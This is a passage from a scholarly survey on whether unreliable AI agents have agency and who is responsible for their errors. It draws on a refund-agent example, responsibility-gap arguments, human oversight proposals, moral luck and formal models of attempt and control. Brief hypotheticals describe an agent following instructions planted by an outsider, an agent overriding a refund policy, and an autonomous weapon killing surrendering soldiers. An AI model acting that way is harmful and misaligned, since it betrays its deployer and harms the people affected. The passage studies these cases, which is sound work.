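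Their sixth capacity is the most directly relevant to luck. They argue that a system can solve problems itself, rather than having chance or outside manipulation solve them, partly because it keeps adjusting when results differ from its expectations. A system that fails, notices and changes course may therefore have a better claim to agency than one that succeeds by accident.

Other graded accounts choose different dimensions. Leonard Dung's profile consists of goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Butlin has argued that reinforcement learners can act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead. *Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article in *Mind & Language*, instead identifies a single essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently.

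Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, separate agency from intelligence. They propose to measure how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it proceeds without human help, and how persistently it pursues a goal, which includes changing strategy when a first attempt fails. They argue that most tests of AI agents confuse agency with competence because they count completed tasks. If they are right, a low success rate may reflect a lack of competence rather than a lack of agency. They propose measuring the three dimensions from a model's internal activity but have not yet reported results.

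### The case against

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a symposium at which the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran described present AI as "intelligence without agency", the reverse of Floridi's formula. Barandiaran, who has developed this view with Lola Almendros, holds that agency requires individuality (the agent is a distinct individual that keeps itself going), normativity (some outcomes matter to it) and interactional asymmetry (it is a source of its interactions with the world rather than merely undergoing them). On his view, living organisms meet these conditions in ways that language models don't.

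A bacterium that swims away from its food and starves has failed by a standard that comes from its own survival. A refund agent that pays twice has failed only by the marketplace's standard, and the loss falls on a seller. Making the agent more reliable wouldn't give it a standard of its own, since an agent that never made a mistake would have just as little at stake.

Another speaker at the symposium, Clémence Bergerot, applied very similar criteria to reinforcement learning and found rudimentary forms of all three, although designers set the system's goals and its boundary. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose biology and upbringing also shape them. This answers the objection that an AI agent's goals come from outside, but not Barandiaran's objection that the system has nothing to lose. Companies are a harder case for Barandiaran because they aren't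 organisms, yet they go bankrupt if enough of their actions fail.

Anandi Hattiangadi attacked a different part of the case for machine agency. According to Facal, she argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that they resemble agents because they reproduce patterns in human language. List can't answer this by pointing to fluent behaviour, since she has another explanation for it. Tool use gives him a better reply. The agent resends the refund unless the ledger already shows it, so something in the system tracks a fact about the world and guides what the system does next. Whether that counts as a belief depends on what else a belief requires, and Hattiangadi may well think it requires more than this.

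In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that agency is a property of the individual system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another, and that these attributions vary with the observer and the setting. Samoan grammar, for instance, can give overt clues to whether a speaker sees someone as an agent. They also cite an experiment in which chatbots seemed agentic to some participants and not to others. They conclude that it is a mistake to ask how much agency a model has, and that this mistake is convenient for companies that may want to blame their "agents" for what their products do.

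The evidence that people differ in whom they treat as an agent doesn't show that there is nothing for them to be right or wrong about. An engineer can find out whether a refund agent changes its plan after a timeout without asking anyone how agentic it seems. Timaite and Castelle have a stronger case about accountability, because whom we ask to explain a harm is a social arrangement. Their worry about blame also assumes that if a system is an agent, it is the one to blame, which doesn't follow if an agent need not be a moral agent.

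### Moral agency

Floridi and Sanders call some artificial systems moral agents, but in an unusual sense that requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. They define morality as a threshold on what the system does. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

If the threshold for the marketplace is that no order may receive two refunds, the agent that retries blindly and the one that checks the ledger both count as evil, because each makes some double payments. The agent that does nothing after a timeout counts as good, although it leaves some customers without refunds. Floridi and Sanders could choose a better threshold, but under any strict rule about outcomes, a single lost reply would be enough to make an agent evil. Their notion may help a deployer sort acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, but it can't be used to decide whether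 a system deserves blame.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* distinguishes the user's view of a system from the designer's. It argues that if a table the system can't modify controls what it does, the designer can see that it isn't a moral agent, however independent it looks to a user. A retry rule that a programmer wrote into refund software is an example of such a table.

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. In her view, they lack mental states, and even if we described them as having some, they would lack the intentions to act that arise from an agent's freedom. But they differ from rocks and rivers because people design them for a purpose. When someone acts with a computer, the designer's intentions and the computer's workings become part of the action, so a moral assessment of it should include the user, the designer and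 the computer. Her argument is compatible with a modest profile on Chai and Railton's scale, because it implies that the refund agent is not a moral agent but leaves open whether it pursues goals.

List thinks an AI system could become a moral agent under certain conditions, and he again relies on the comparison with companies. He acknowledges that Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä conclude instead that neither robots nor collective agents bear moral responsibility. The comparison alone doesn't show which view is right.

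Chai and Railton are more interested in accountability. Regulators can fine a company or break it up even though it has no unified mind or moral emotions, and they suggest that the law could treat AI agents in much the same way. In their view, an agent only needs to be able to follow or violate norms and to be open to benefits and harms. The second requirement is harder to meet. A fine affects a company because its owners lose money and its managers can change course, but a refund agent has nothing obvious to lose. If the fine comes out of the deployer's account, the deployer has the reason to change, rather than the agent.

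In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada also distinguishes agency from responsibility. He describes reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems, then asks whether an agent built that way could ever deserve praise or blame.

### How the accounts judge the two refund agents

One version of the refund agent retries blindly, and the other checks the ledger. The accounts differ on whether either version is an agent. None of the verdicts below concerns moral agency.

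| Account | Does unreliable action defeat agency? | Retries blindly | Checks the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | No | An agent, if it can change its rules at the chosen level | The same |
| List | No, but erratic choices weaken the evidence | Doubtful, because a fixed rule explains the resending | Likelier, because it acts on a representation of what happened |
| Butlin | No | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |
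| Chai and Railton | No, especially if it adjusts | Low profile | Higher, because it monitors its own progress |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | No, if it can model the alternatives | No sign of the essential property | Some sign of it |
| Barandiaran | Irrelevant | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Timaite and Castelle | Only if people stop treating it as an agent | Depends on the people around it | Depends on the people around it |

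Accounts that do separate the two versions do so by how they handle uncertainty, not by how often they succeed. For example, the agent that does nothing after a timeout settles more orders correctly than the one that retries blindly, but it does this by giving up whenever something goes wrong. Boddy and Joseph would presumably give it a low score for persistence.

The verdicts also depend on the assumption that the AI agent itself decides to check. A programmer could instead write the check into the surrounding software, which would consult the ledger after every timeout without involving the model. The payments would be the same. Whether the agent would still be monitoring its own progress depends on whether that software is part of the agent.

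### Where the agent ends and its tools begin

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides an AI agent into a model that produces text, the software that runs it (the runtime), and the tools. The runtime writes the prompts, stores the memory and turns the model's text into tool calls. It often also controls when to stop, whether to retry and how to recover from errors. The model receives information about any of this only if the runtime puts it into text the model can read. The term "Cartesian cut" alludes to Descartes' split between mind and body, but the paper uses it to describe engineering and makes no claim about minds.

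A language model first learns to predict text, and engineers add control afterwards. The paper argues that the brain does not separate the two. It predicts in order to control the body, and the parts that predict are closely connected to the parts that move muscles and process sensations. People also use notebooks and calculators, but an AI agent may rely on outside software even for its memory and part of its decision-making.

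Suppose the runtime resends a payment after a timeout and passes only the second reply to the model. The model has asked for one refund and received one confirmation. Everything it could observe went according to plan, but the customer has two payments. Whether the agent made a mistake or had bad luck depends on what we count as the agent:

| What counts as the agent | The lost reply | The runtime's blind retry |
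|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Bad luck | Bad luck |
| The model and the runtime | Bad luck | The agent's own failure |
| The model, the runtime and the payment tool | The agent's own failure | The agent's own failure |

The model alone is a poor candidate for the agent. It can't move money without a runtime, and Chai and Railton likewise say that a bare language model can't act except by responding to prompts. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on its prompts, memory format and retry rules. A profile of the model in one runtime may therefore be wrong in another.

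The payment tool is less plausibly part of the agent than the runtime is, because other businesses use it, another company maintains it, and the agent can neither inspect nor repair it. List's comparison with companies illustrates the difference. A company's own payment procedures are part of how it acts, so the company has made a mistake if they make a clerk pay a bill twice. If its bank loses a message, the company has had bad luck, although it may still be careless about what it does next.

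Whether a part belongs to an agent depends on more than whether the agent can monitor and correct it while acting. That test fits Frankfurt's idea of guidance, but it gives the wrong answer about Davidson's climber, whose failing nerves were his even though he couldn't correct them. It would also let an AI agent disown any component too faulty to correct. It also matters whether the part exists to serve this agent and whether the agent depends on it from one task to the next. By those standards, a robot's arm and an AI agent's private notes belong to the agent, but a public payment service doesn't. The marketplace's ledger is less clear, since the agent relies on it constantly but so does the accounts department.

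Where we draw the line between agent and tool affects how we measure control, though not the number of double payments. If the payment tool is outside the agent, timeouts are circumstances the agent has to handle, and we can score it on those alone. Of the 500 orders that time out, the blind retrier settles 100 correctly (20%), the agent that does nothing settles 400 (80%), and the one that checks settles 460 (92%). Over all 10,000 refunds, the three scores lie between 96% and 99.6%, because in most calls nothing goes wrong for the agent to handle.

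Developers can also choose how much the model itself controls. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes designs in which people keep the power to act and the model only advises or plans, and others that train the system to handle its own memory, retries and recovery. The second kind has more of the capacities that Chai and Railton list, and more of its mistakes would be its own. The paper warns that it would also be harder to audit. With a separate runtime, an investigator can read the retry rule and find out who wrote it.

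## Whether unreliable AI action leaves nobody to blame

A programmer may write a retry rule that helps cause a double payment and still not deserve blame for the payment. Philosophers have debated for two decades whether AI systems can cause harm for which somebody seems to deserve blame but nobody does. They call this a responsibility gap, a term from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

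### The argument from lost control

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, which lets the operator control it, and responsibility passes from the manufacturer to the operator along with that control. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode.

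Learning machines upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will approach the shortest possible, but it couldn't have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes.

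The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and enough knowledge of the relevant facts.
- Makers and operators of learning machines lack that control and foresight for some of what the machines do.
- The machine can't deserve blame either.
- Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harm.

Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines or face the responsibility gap. He considers stopping unrealistic because simpler programs can't explore planets or manage traffic. Most of his article is about how makers and operators lose control of the machines, and he gives no real argument that machines can't deserve blame.

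He also accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Since that vehicle doesn't learn, his complaint about learning machines must be that they make such cases much more common, or that they tempt people to blame someone unfairly.

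The refund agent doesn't fit the argument well, because its double payments come from lost replies and a fixed retry rule, neither of which has to change for the payments to occur. It resembles the lift only in that nobody can predict which order will go wrong, so whether it creates a responsibility gap depends on whether blame requires foreseeing the particular failure.

### Weapons that choose their targets

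Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, supplies the missing argument about machines. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** If they weren't negligent and warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. An autonomous weapon can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
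- **The commanding officer.** The more the weapon decides for itself, the less the officer's orders control it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.
- **The machine.** Blame makes sense only if punishment does, and punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine recompense if it turned out to be innocent.

A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone from dying. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain like child soldiers for the foreseeable future, acting too independently for their commanders to control them but not responsible for what they do. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

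His argument has an exception. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people can't always predict its behaviour, Sparrow says that using it may be like firing long-range artillery. The officer knows that some shells will land off target and remains responsible for the decision to fire. He thinks this comparison fails for weapons that really choose their own targets. But the artillery comparison suits an AI agent that pays twice because a reply got lost. An agent that decides to ignore the marketplace's refund policy because of a customer's story would be closer to the aircraft.

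### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of several problems:

- **Culpability.** Something avoidable goes wrong, but everyone involved has a good excuse. A car crash may involve a driver, a manufacturer, several software suppliers and a regulator, none of whom could have predicted it alone.
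- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain their own actions to one another. For example, a doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system produced a diagnosis.
- **Public accountability.** Officials can't explain decisions to citizens. In some US states, private contractors couldn't or wouldn't say why their systems had made mistakes about welfare benefits.
- **Active responsibility.** People who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

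Only the culpability gap follows from Matthias's premises. The other gaps can exist even when someone is plainly to blame, and they don't require a machine that learns. Suppose the marketplace assumes that the payment service blocks duplicates, while the service assumes that its customers will send idempotency keys. Neither has taken on the job of preventing double payments, so there is a gap in active responsibility. The two companies could close it before anyone lost money by agreeing on who will do that job.

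Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the problem of many hands created culpability gaps in bureaucracies and companies long before AI. They worry about these gaps because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and because victims may go without compensation.

### Replies to the argument

One objection to the premise that makers and operators lack control is that they had it earlier. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that then kills civilians unlawfully. They say the same of a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behavior well enough. They are less sure about developers, who usually have less say over deployment. Matthias allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper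 warnings, but he calls this "a different point". It is different only if blame for selling the lift can't extend to what the lift later does.

Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* similarly replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls Sparrow's argument flawed and denies more generally that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

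*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) restates the responsibility gap for today's AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt can predict what an agent will do, because it may hallucinate or follow instructions an outsider planted. Krook concludes that an agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. This is plausible for crimes that require intent, since a user who asks for something lawful doesn't intend any fraud the agent commits. It is less plausible for blame in general, because people can deserve blame for carelessly risking harm they didn't intend.

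Some critics also dispute the premise that machines can't deserve blame. List considers holding the system itself responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving some AI agents duties and penalties without settling whether they are conscious. It compares this to maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize the operating funds of an AI agent that paid its own server costs and kept running after its owner died. That might compensate a victim, but it wouldn't meet Sparrow's standard for punishment, because the agent needn't suffer. It would also do little for the marketplace's sellers, who already know whom to ask for their money.

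Other critics accept that nobody may be to blame but deny that this is a special problem. Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs reject the claim that AI creates a distinctive responsibility gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. They would accept AI failures too if the technology lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as technically feasible.

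Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but it is still unclear what reasonable care requires of someone who deploys an unpredictable AI system. They also object to leaving the acceptable failure rate to engineers, whose idea of reasonable care may differ from the public's. In the marketplace, sellers would have good reason to want a say in how many double payments are tolerable.

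Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp shift the focus from blame to control. They argue that we should worry less about finding someone to blame after a harm and more about whether the system's risks are morally acceptable. The marketplace then has a clearer task, since it can lower its rate of double payments without resolving who deserves blame for each one. But this view leaves open what anyone owes a seller who has already lost money.

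John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are useful, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might welcome that relief. But this defence only covers choices in which every option is terrible, so it does not help a company that could have prevented the harm cheaply.

### Responsibility without fault

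People sometimes take responsibility for things that weren't their fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance, like someone signing a blank cheque. Maximilian Kiener also argues that people can take responsibility for what AI systems do. Trystan Goetze holds that designers can owe it to the people harmed to take responsibility, because designers are so closely connected to what their systems do.

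Sparrow would presumably compare Goetze's designers to parents whose children have left home. But the marketplace is more like a parent whose child still lives at home, because it can read the refund agent's records, change its rules and switch it off at any time.

If blame does require control, these proposals don't refute the first premise, because they concern a different kind of responsibility. Someone who accepts responsibility for a blameless accident may have to explain it, apologise or pay compensation, but accepting responsibility doesn't make them a worse person. It can also be unfair if an employer pressures a junior employee into it. Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control.

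Kiener's account of answerability explains why someone may owe an answer without being at fault. David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to prevent, such as an unforeseeable one. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply that she may have had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. If her role required her to guard against them, she must answer for the harm even if her precautions were faultless. They call this strict moral answerability, after strict liability in law.

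### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to keep people responsible for automated systems without having them watch every action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe its two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what the system can and can't do, and recognises that others may legitimately hold her accountable for it.

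A self-driving car on a dedicated lane with readable signs could meet these conditions without supervision. A system that reprograms itself might not meet them even under supervision, because it could stop responding to anyone's reasons.

Tracking depends on how the agent would act if the facts were different. The refund agent that retries without checking the ledger would resend a payment whether or not the ledger listed it, so it ignores a fact that matters a great deal to sellers. The version that checks the ledger responds to that fact. Tracing may fail for either version if the marketplace bought the agent from another company and nobody at either company knows what it does after a timeout.

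The tracking condition also has to specify whose reasons count. A marketplace might care only about pleasing customers, and an agent that tracked this preference perfectly would keep paying them twice at the sellers' expense. Veluwenkamp therefore argues that a system should track the reasons that really count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate the person in charge. But if such reasons apply to everyone equally, tracking them wouldn't identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons apply to people because of their roles. The marketplace holds sellers' money, so it has a special reason to protect their balances, whatever its managers care about.

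In decision theory, the quality of a choice depends on the probabilities and values of its possible results, so a system can respond correctly to every reason and still cause harm. In the 140 cases where the marketplace's ledger shows no refund, resending causes 40 double payments, while not resending leaves 100 customers unpaid. Resending is the better policy unless a double payment is more than two and a half times as bad as an unpaid refund.

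An agent that resends can therefore track the marketplace's reasons even in the 40 cases that go wrong. Tracking has to concern how the system handles uncertainty, since no system can respond to a fact that its evidence doesn't reveal. It also requires someone to decide how bad each kind of failure is. If nobody does this deliberately, the programmer who copied a default retry setting has in effect decided it.

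### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues apply these ideas to agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Each refusal of a meeting may be reasonable, but after a week most of the refusals have gone to students who wanted supervision. If the head of the group had to approve every message, the secretary would be pointless, and a general review of its work might come too late or miss what she cares about.

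They propose anticipatory oversight, in which the head of the group sets the terms before the agent acts. She writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the terms. She might learn from the refusals that she had never told the agent how much supervision matters to her.

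For the marketplace, the terms could require the agent to hand staff any timed-out order missing from the ledger. Staff would then handle 140 cases instead of 10,000. They could wait, or check with the payment service, before deciding whether to resend.

Baum and colleagues distinguish several ways this arrangement can fail. If the head of the group wrote careless terms or never read the records, she may deserve blame. If she did her part but the system didn't follow her terms, its provider must answer for the harm. If everyone did their part and harm still occurred, she must explain what happened but doesn't necessarily deserve blame. More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm, because answerability isn't a fixed amount divided among them.

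This guarantees that somebody owes an explanation, at least where one person or company is in charge of the agent. It leaves the culpability gap open when everyone was careful, which is the right result if blame requires fault. Baum and colleagues admit that written terms and regular inspections can end up satisfying regulators without changing what the agent does. They also hold that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and current technology can't support it, nobody should deploy them yet. Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason.

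### Knowing the rate but not the victim

If the blind agent pays twice in 4% of cases, the marketplace can expect about 40 double refunds in every 1,000, but it can't tell which sellers will lose money. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he says, that doesn't guarantee that a lift won't make an error, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible.

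He is right that a rate guarantees nothing about a single case, but people can deserve blame for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a crowded street can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whom they would hit. Sparrow similarly explains that we blame those who use weapons of mass destruction for all the resulting deaths because they could reasonably be expected to know that civilians were likely to die, and because nobody else is a plausible candidate for blame. He doubts that either condition will hold for autonomous weapons, but a marketplace that knows its rate of double payments clearly meets the first.

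Foreseeing the rate of harm isn't enough for blame, however. The risk must also have been unjustified given the alternatives. A hospital knows that a few patients will react badly to an anaesthetic, but it does nothing wrong by using it if the operations are worthwhile, the patients consent and no safer drug is available. Checking the ledger would have prevented 36 of the marketplace's 40 double refunds. An idempotency key would have prevented the other four as well, so blame for those depends on whether a payment tool that accepts keys was available at a reasonable price.

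The marketplace may even be able to identify the 36 afterwards from its records. If the ledger already listed a refund when the agent resent it, that seller lost money because nobody had told the agent to check the ledger first. The marketplace couldn't foresee that this particular seller would lose money, but it can see later that an easy check would have protected him.

The line between foreseeing a rate and foreseeing a particular failure also isn't sharp. Suppose all the timeouts come from a group of small banks that handle a tenth of the orders. Half of the group's orders time out and 40% of the group's orders lead to double payments, while the rest of the marketplace has none. A manager who looked only at the 4% average would miss that some sellers faced a much greater risk than others. As she divides the cases more finely, she gets closer to predicting individual failures, and the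 excuse that they came as a surprise gets weaker.

### When nobody measured the rate

A deployer who never measured the error rate can say that he didn't foresee the harm. Whether this excuses him depends partly on how easily he could have found out the rate. The table assumes that test refunds time out as often as real ones, that the test refunds are independent of each other, and that the tester counts payments instead of trusting the agent's reports.

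| True rate of double payments | Chance that 100 test refunds reveal none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7% | 74 |
| 0.4% | 67% | 748 |

A marketplace that didn't run even 100 tests on the blind agent has a poor excuse. The same 100 tests would probably find nothing wrong with the careful agent, so a deployer who ran them could be honestly mistaken about it. A tester would need about 300,000 trials to have the same 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 actions. Matthias's argument is strongest for failures this rare, although a deployer may at least know that he can't rule out a rare disaster.

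If only people who knew the error rate could deserve blame, managers could escape blame by not measuring it. On Zimmerman's view of ignorance, a manager who avoided testing because she feared the result would still be to blame, but one who never thought of testing might not be. Both had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, which on Kiener's view is a reason to demand an explanation from them. The manager who never thought of testing probably deserves blame too, because anyone who puts software in charge of other people's money has taken on the job of thinking about its errors.

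Measuring the error rate once may not be enough, because it can change when the machine learns, a developer updates the model, or a payment service becomes overloaded. If a system changes quickly, its deployer may struggle to know the current rate. He can still keep counting failures and stop the system when they exceed a limit he set beforehand.

### Two careful deployers and one unlucky outcome

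Suppose two marketplaces use the careful agent, which pays twice in 0.4% of cases, and each makes 250 refunds. Each can expect one double payment on average, but has about a 37% chance of none and an 8% chance of three or more. If one has none and the other has three, it seems unfair to blame the second more, since both took the same precautions.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous as moral luck. Nagel pointed out that we think people deserve blame only for what they control, yet we blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian far more than one who swerves onto an empty pavement. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing.

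Williams's driver is the better comparison for the two careful marketplaces. Neither deserves blame, but the unlucky one has to repay three sellers and give three explanations, and something would be wrong with a manager who was unconcerned because the rate was within the agreed limit. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about oversight. Luck affects whether the terms a person set cover the case that arises. She is answerable either way, but blame depends on whether a gap in those terms was her fault.

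Two marketplaces that both use the blind agent are a closer match for Nagel's drivers. A small marketplace that makes 50 refunds has a 13% chance of never paying one twice. If it avoids double payments and the other doesn't, people will probably blame only the one whose sellers lost money. Zimmerman offers a way to reconcile this with the idea that luck shouldn't affect blame. He argues that the unlucky party is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree. On this view, the marketplaces are equally to blame because they were equally careless, though only one is to blame for sellers' losses.

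This fits the refund case well, because we know how careful each marketplace was. Often we don't know how careful people were, and then a bad result is evidence that somebody was careless. Some of the extra blame we give to unlucky people may come from this inference, which we need less when we know the error rate.

Luck also matters less as the number of actions grows. Over 10,000 refunds, the careful agent will usually make between 28 and 52 double payments. If one marketplace has 40 and another of the same size has 400, they probably weren't equally careful. But for an agent that could cause one very serious accident in several years of use, a clean record is weak evidence of how careful the deployer was.

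## Formal models of attempt, success and blame

To compare how careful two marketplaces were, we need to know what each did, what else it could have done, and how likely each option was to cause harm. Logicians and computer scientists have defined such comparisons precisely enough to calculate them. We can then check by calculation whether a definition contradicts itself or gives an absurd answer in a simple case, but not whether it captures what people mean by trying or by blame.

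### Acting as guaranteeing a result

Stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), which Nuel Belnap and others developed, is a leading formal theory of agency in philosophy. In a stit model, several futures are open at any moment, and a choice rules out some of them. An agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every future that the agent's choice leaves open, whatever anyone else does. Many versions add that the agent must have had another choice that didn't guarantee the result, so that nobody counts as seeing to it that the sun rises.

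This standard is very hard to meet with an unreliable tool. A refund agent that sends one request and then stops hasn't seen to it that the customer gets paid, because one request in a hundred has no effect. An agent that retries after every timeout sees to it that the customer gets at least one refund, since a second call always works, but not that the customer gets only one. Only an idempotency key guarantees a single refund, so checking the ledger isn't enough. In stit logic, the careful agent therefore never sees to it that a customer gets exactly one refund, even though 9,960 out of 10,000 customers do.

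### Acting with a chance of success

Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, considers this a shortcoming, because real actions can fail. His example is a person who tries to open a door while somebody on the other side holds it shut. She knows what she is choosing to do, but she is wrong about what the other person is doing. Broersen keeps the assumption that agents know their own choices and adds probabilities for what they believe about other agents' choices. Those other agents can include "nature", so a lost reply counts as a choice by nature or by the payment tool.

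An agent calculates a choice's chance of success by adding the probabilities of the other agents' actions that, combined with that choice, would lead to the result. Broersen (2014), in *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, gives an example in which another agent has three options, which the first agent expects with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first agent's choice leads to the result only when combined with either of the last two, its chance of success is 0.4. Broersen writes [ag xstit≥c]φ to mean that agent ag makes a choice it believes has a chance of at least c of bringing about φ. Guaranteeing a result is the special case in which c is 1.

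A success threshold means little unless it specifies how many actions it covers. If we set c at 0.95, the agent that retries blindly meets the threshold for a single order, because it pays 96% of customers exactly once. Under Broersen's rule for combining results, a choice with at least a chance c of one result and k of another has at least a chance c + k − 1 of both. For two orders, this guarantees the blind agent only 0.92, and its actual chance is about the same if timeouts are independent, so it misses the threshold. The careful agent stays above 0.95 for up to 12 orders.

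### Attempting as making the best choice

Broersen concludes that an agent attempts a result if it believes that no other available choice is more likely to produce the result than the one it makes, and that at least one is less likely to. The chance of success doesn't have to be high, since buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot. But having some chance of success isn't enough, because a choice with a 30% chance of a result has a 70% chance of the opposite and would count as an attempt at both.

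| After a timeout, the agent | Exactly one refund | At least one refund | Two refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Retries blindly | 0.96 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Checks the ledger | 0.996 | 1 | 0.004 |

Blind retrying and checking the ledger are both attempts to pay the customer at least once, but of the two, only checking the ledger is an attempt to produce exactly one refund. Blind retrying isn't, because it has the lowest chance of producing exactly one, even though it passed the 0.95 threshold.

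The last column is a problem for the definition. Of the three procedures, blind retrying has the highest chance of paying twice, so it counts as an attempt to pay twice. We can avoid this by adding a fourth option, such as deliberately sending two refunds. Broersen does something similar in a model of a drunk driver, including a choice that maximises the chance of hitting someone so that driving home doesn't count as an attempt to hit someone. But whether the refund agent is trying to pay customers twice shouldn't depend on whether it has a more effective way of doing it.

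Under Broersen's definition, an action can also stop counting as an attempt when a better option becomes available. If the payment tool starts accepting idempotency keys, using one pays exactly once with probability 1, so checking the ledger no longer counts as an attempt to pay exactly once. The definition fits "doing one's best" better than "trying", since people often try without choosing the best method.

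The definition also depends on what the agent believes. If an agent thinks a timeout always means no money moved, it will believe that blind retrying is certain to pay exactly once, so for that agent blind retrying is an attempt at exactly one refund. The assumption that agents know their own choices fails when the runtime resends a payment without reporting it to the model.

### Control measured as information

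In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure that requires neither beliefs nor goals. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions can carry into its later observations. In information theory, this is the capacity of a channel in which the actions are the messages and the later observations are the received signals.

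Suppose an agent can set a switch to left or right and then sees where it ended up. If the switch always obeys, the agent's choice carries one bit. If the switch inverts the command with probability e, the capacity is

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At e = 0.1, H(e) is about 0.47, so a 10% error rate removes almost half of the agent's empowerment, leaving about 0.53 bits. At a 50% error rate, empowerment is zero because the final position is independent of the command.

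A switch that does the opposite 100% of the time gives the agent a full bit of empowerment again, because an agent that knows about the inversion can control the switch perfectly. An agent that doesn't know will get the wrong result every time, so it has no control over the switch on Shepherd's measure. Empowerment measures how much control the surroundings make available, while Shepherd's success rate measures how much of that control the agent's present plan uses. An engineer would want both figures, because a low success rate with high empowerment means that the agent could do better with the same tool.

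Empowerment also quantifies the difference between Nash's free throws and Mike's dice, because Nash's choice of where to aim carries information about the result and Mike's way of throwing does not. But if Mike can also refuse to throw, he has some empowerment over whether he wins the $20.

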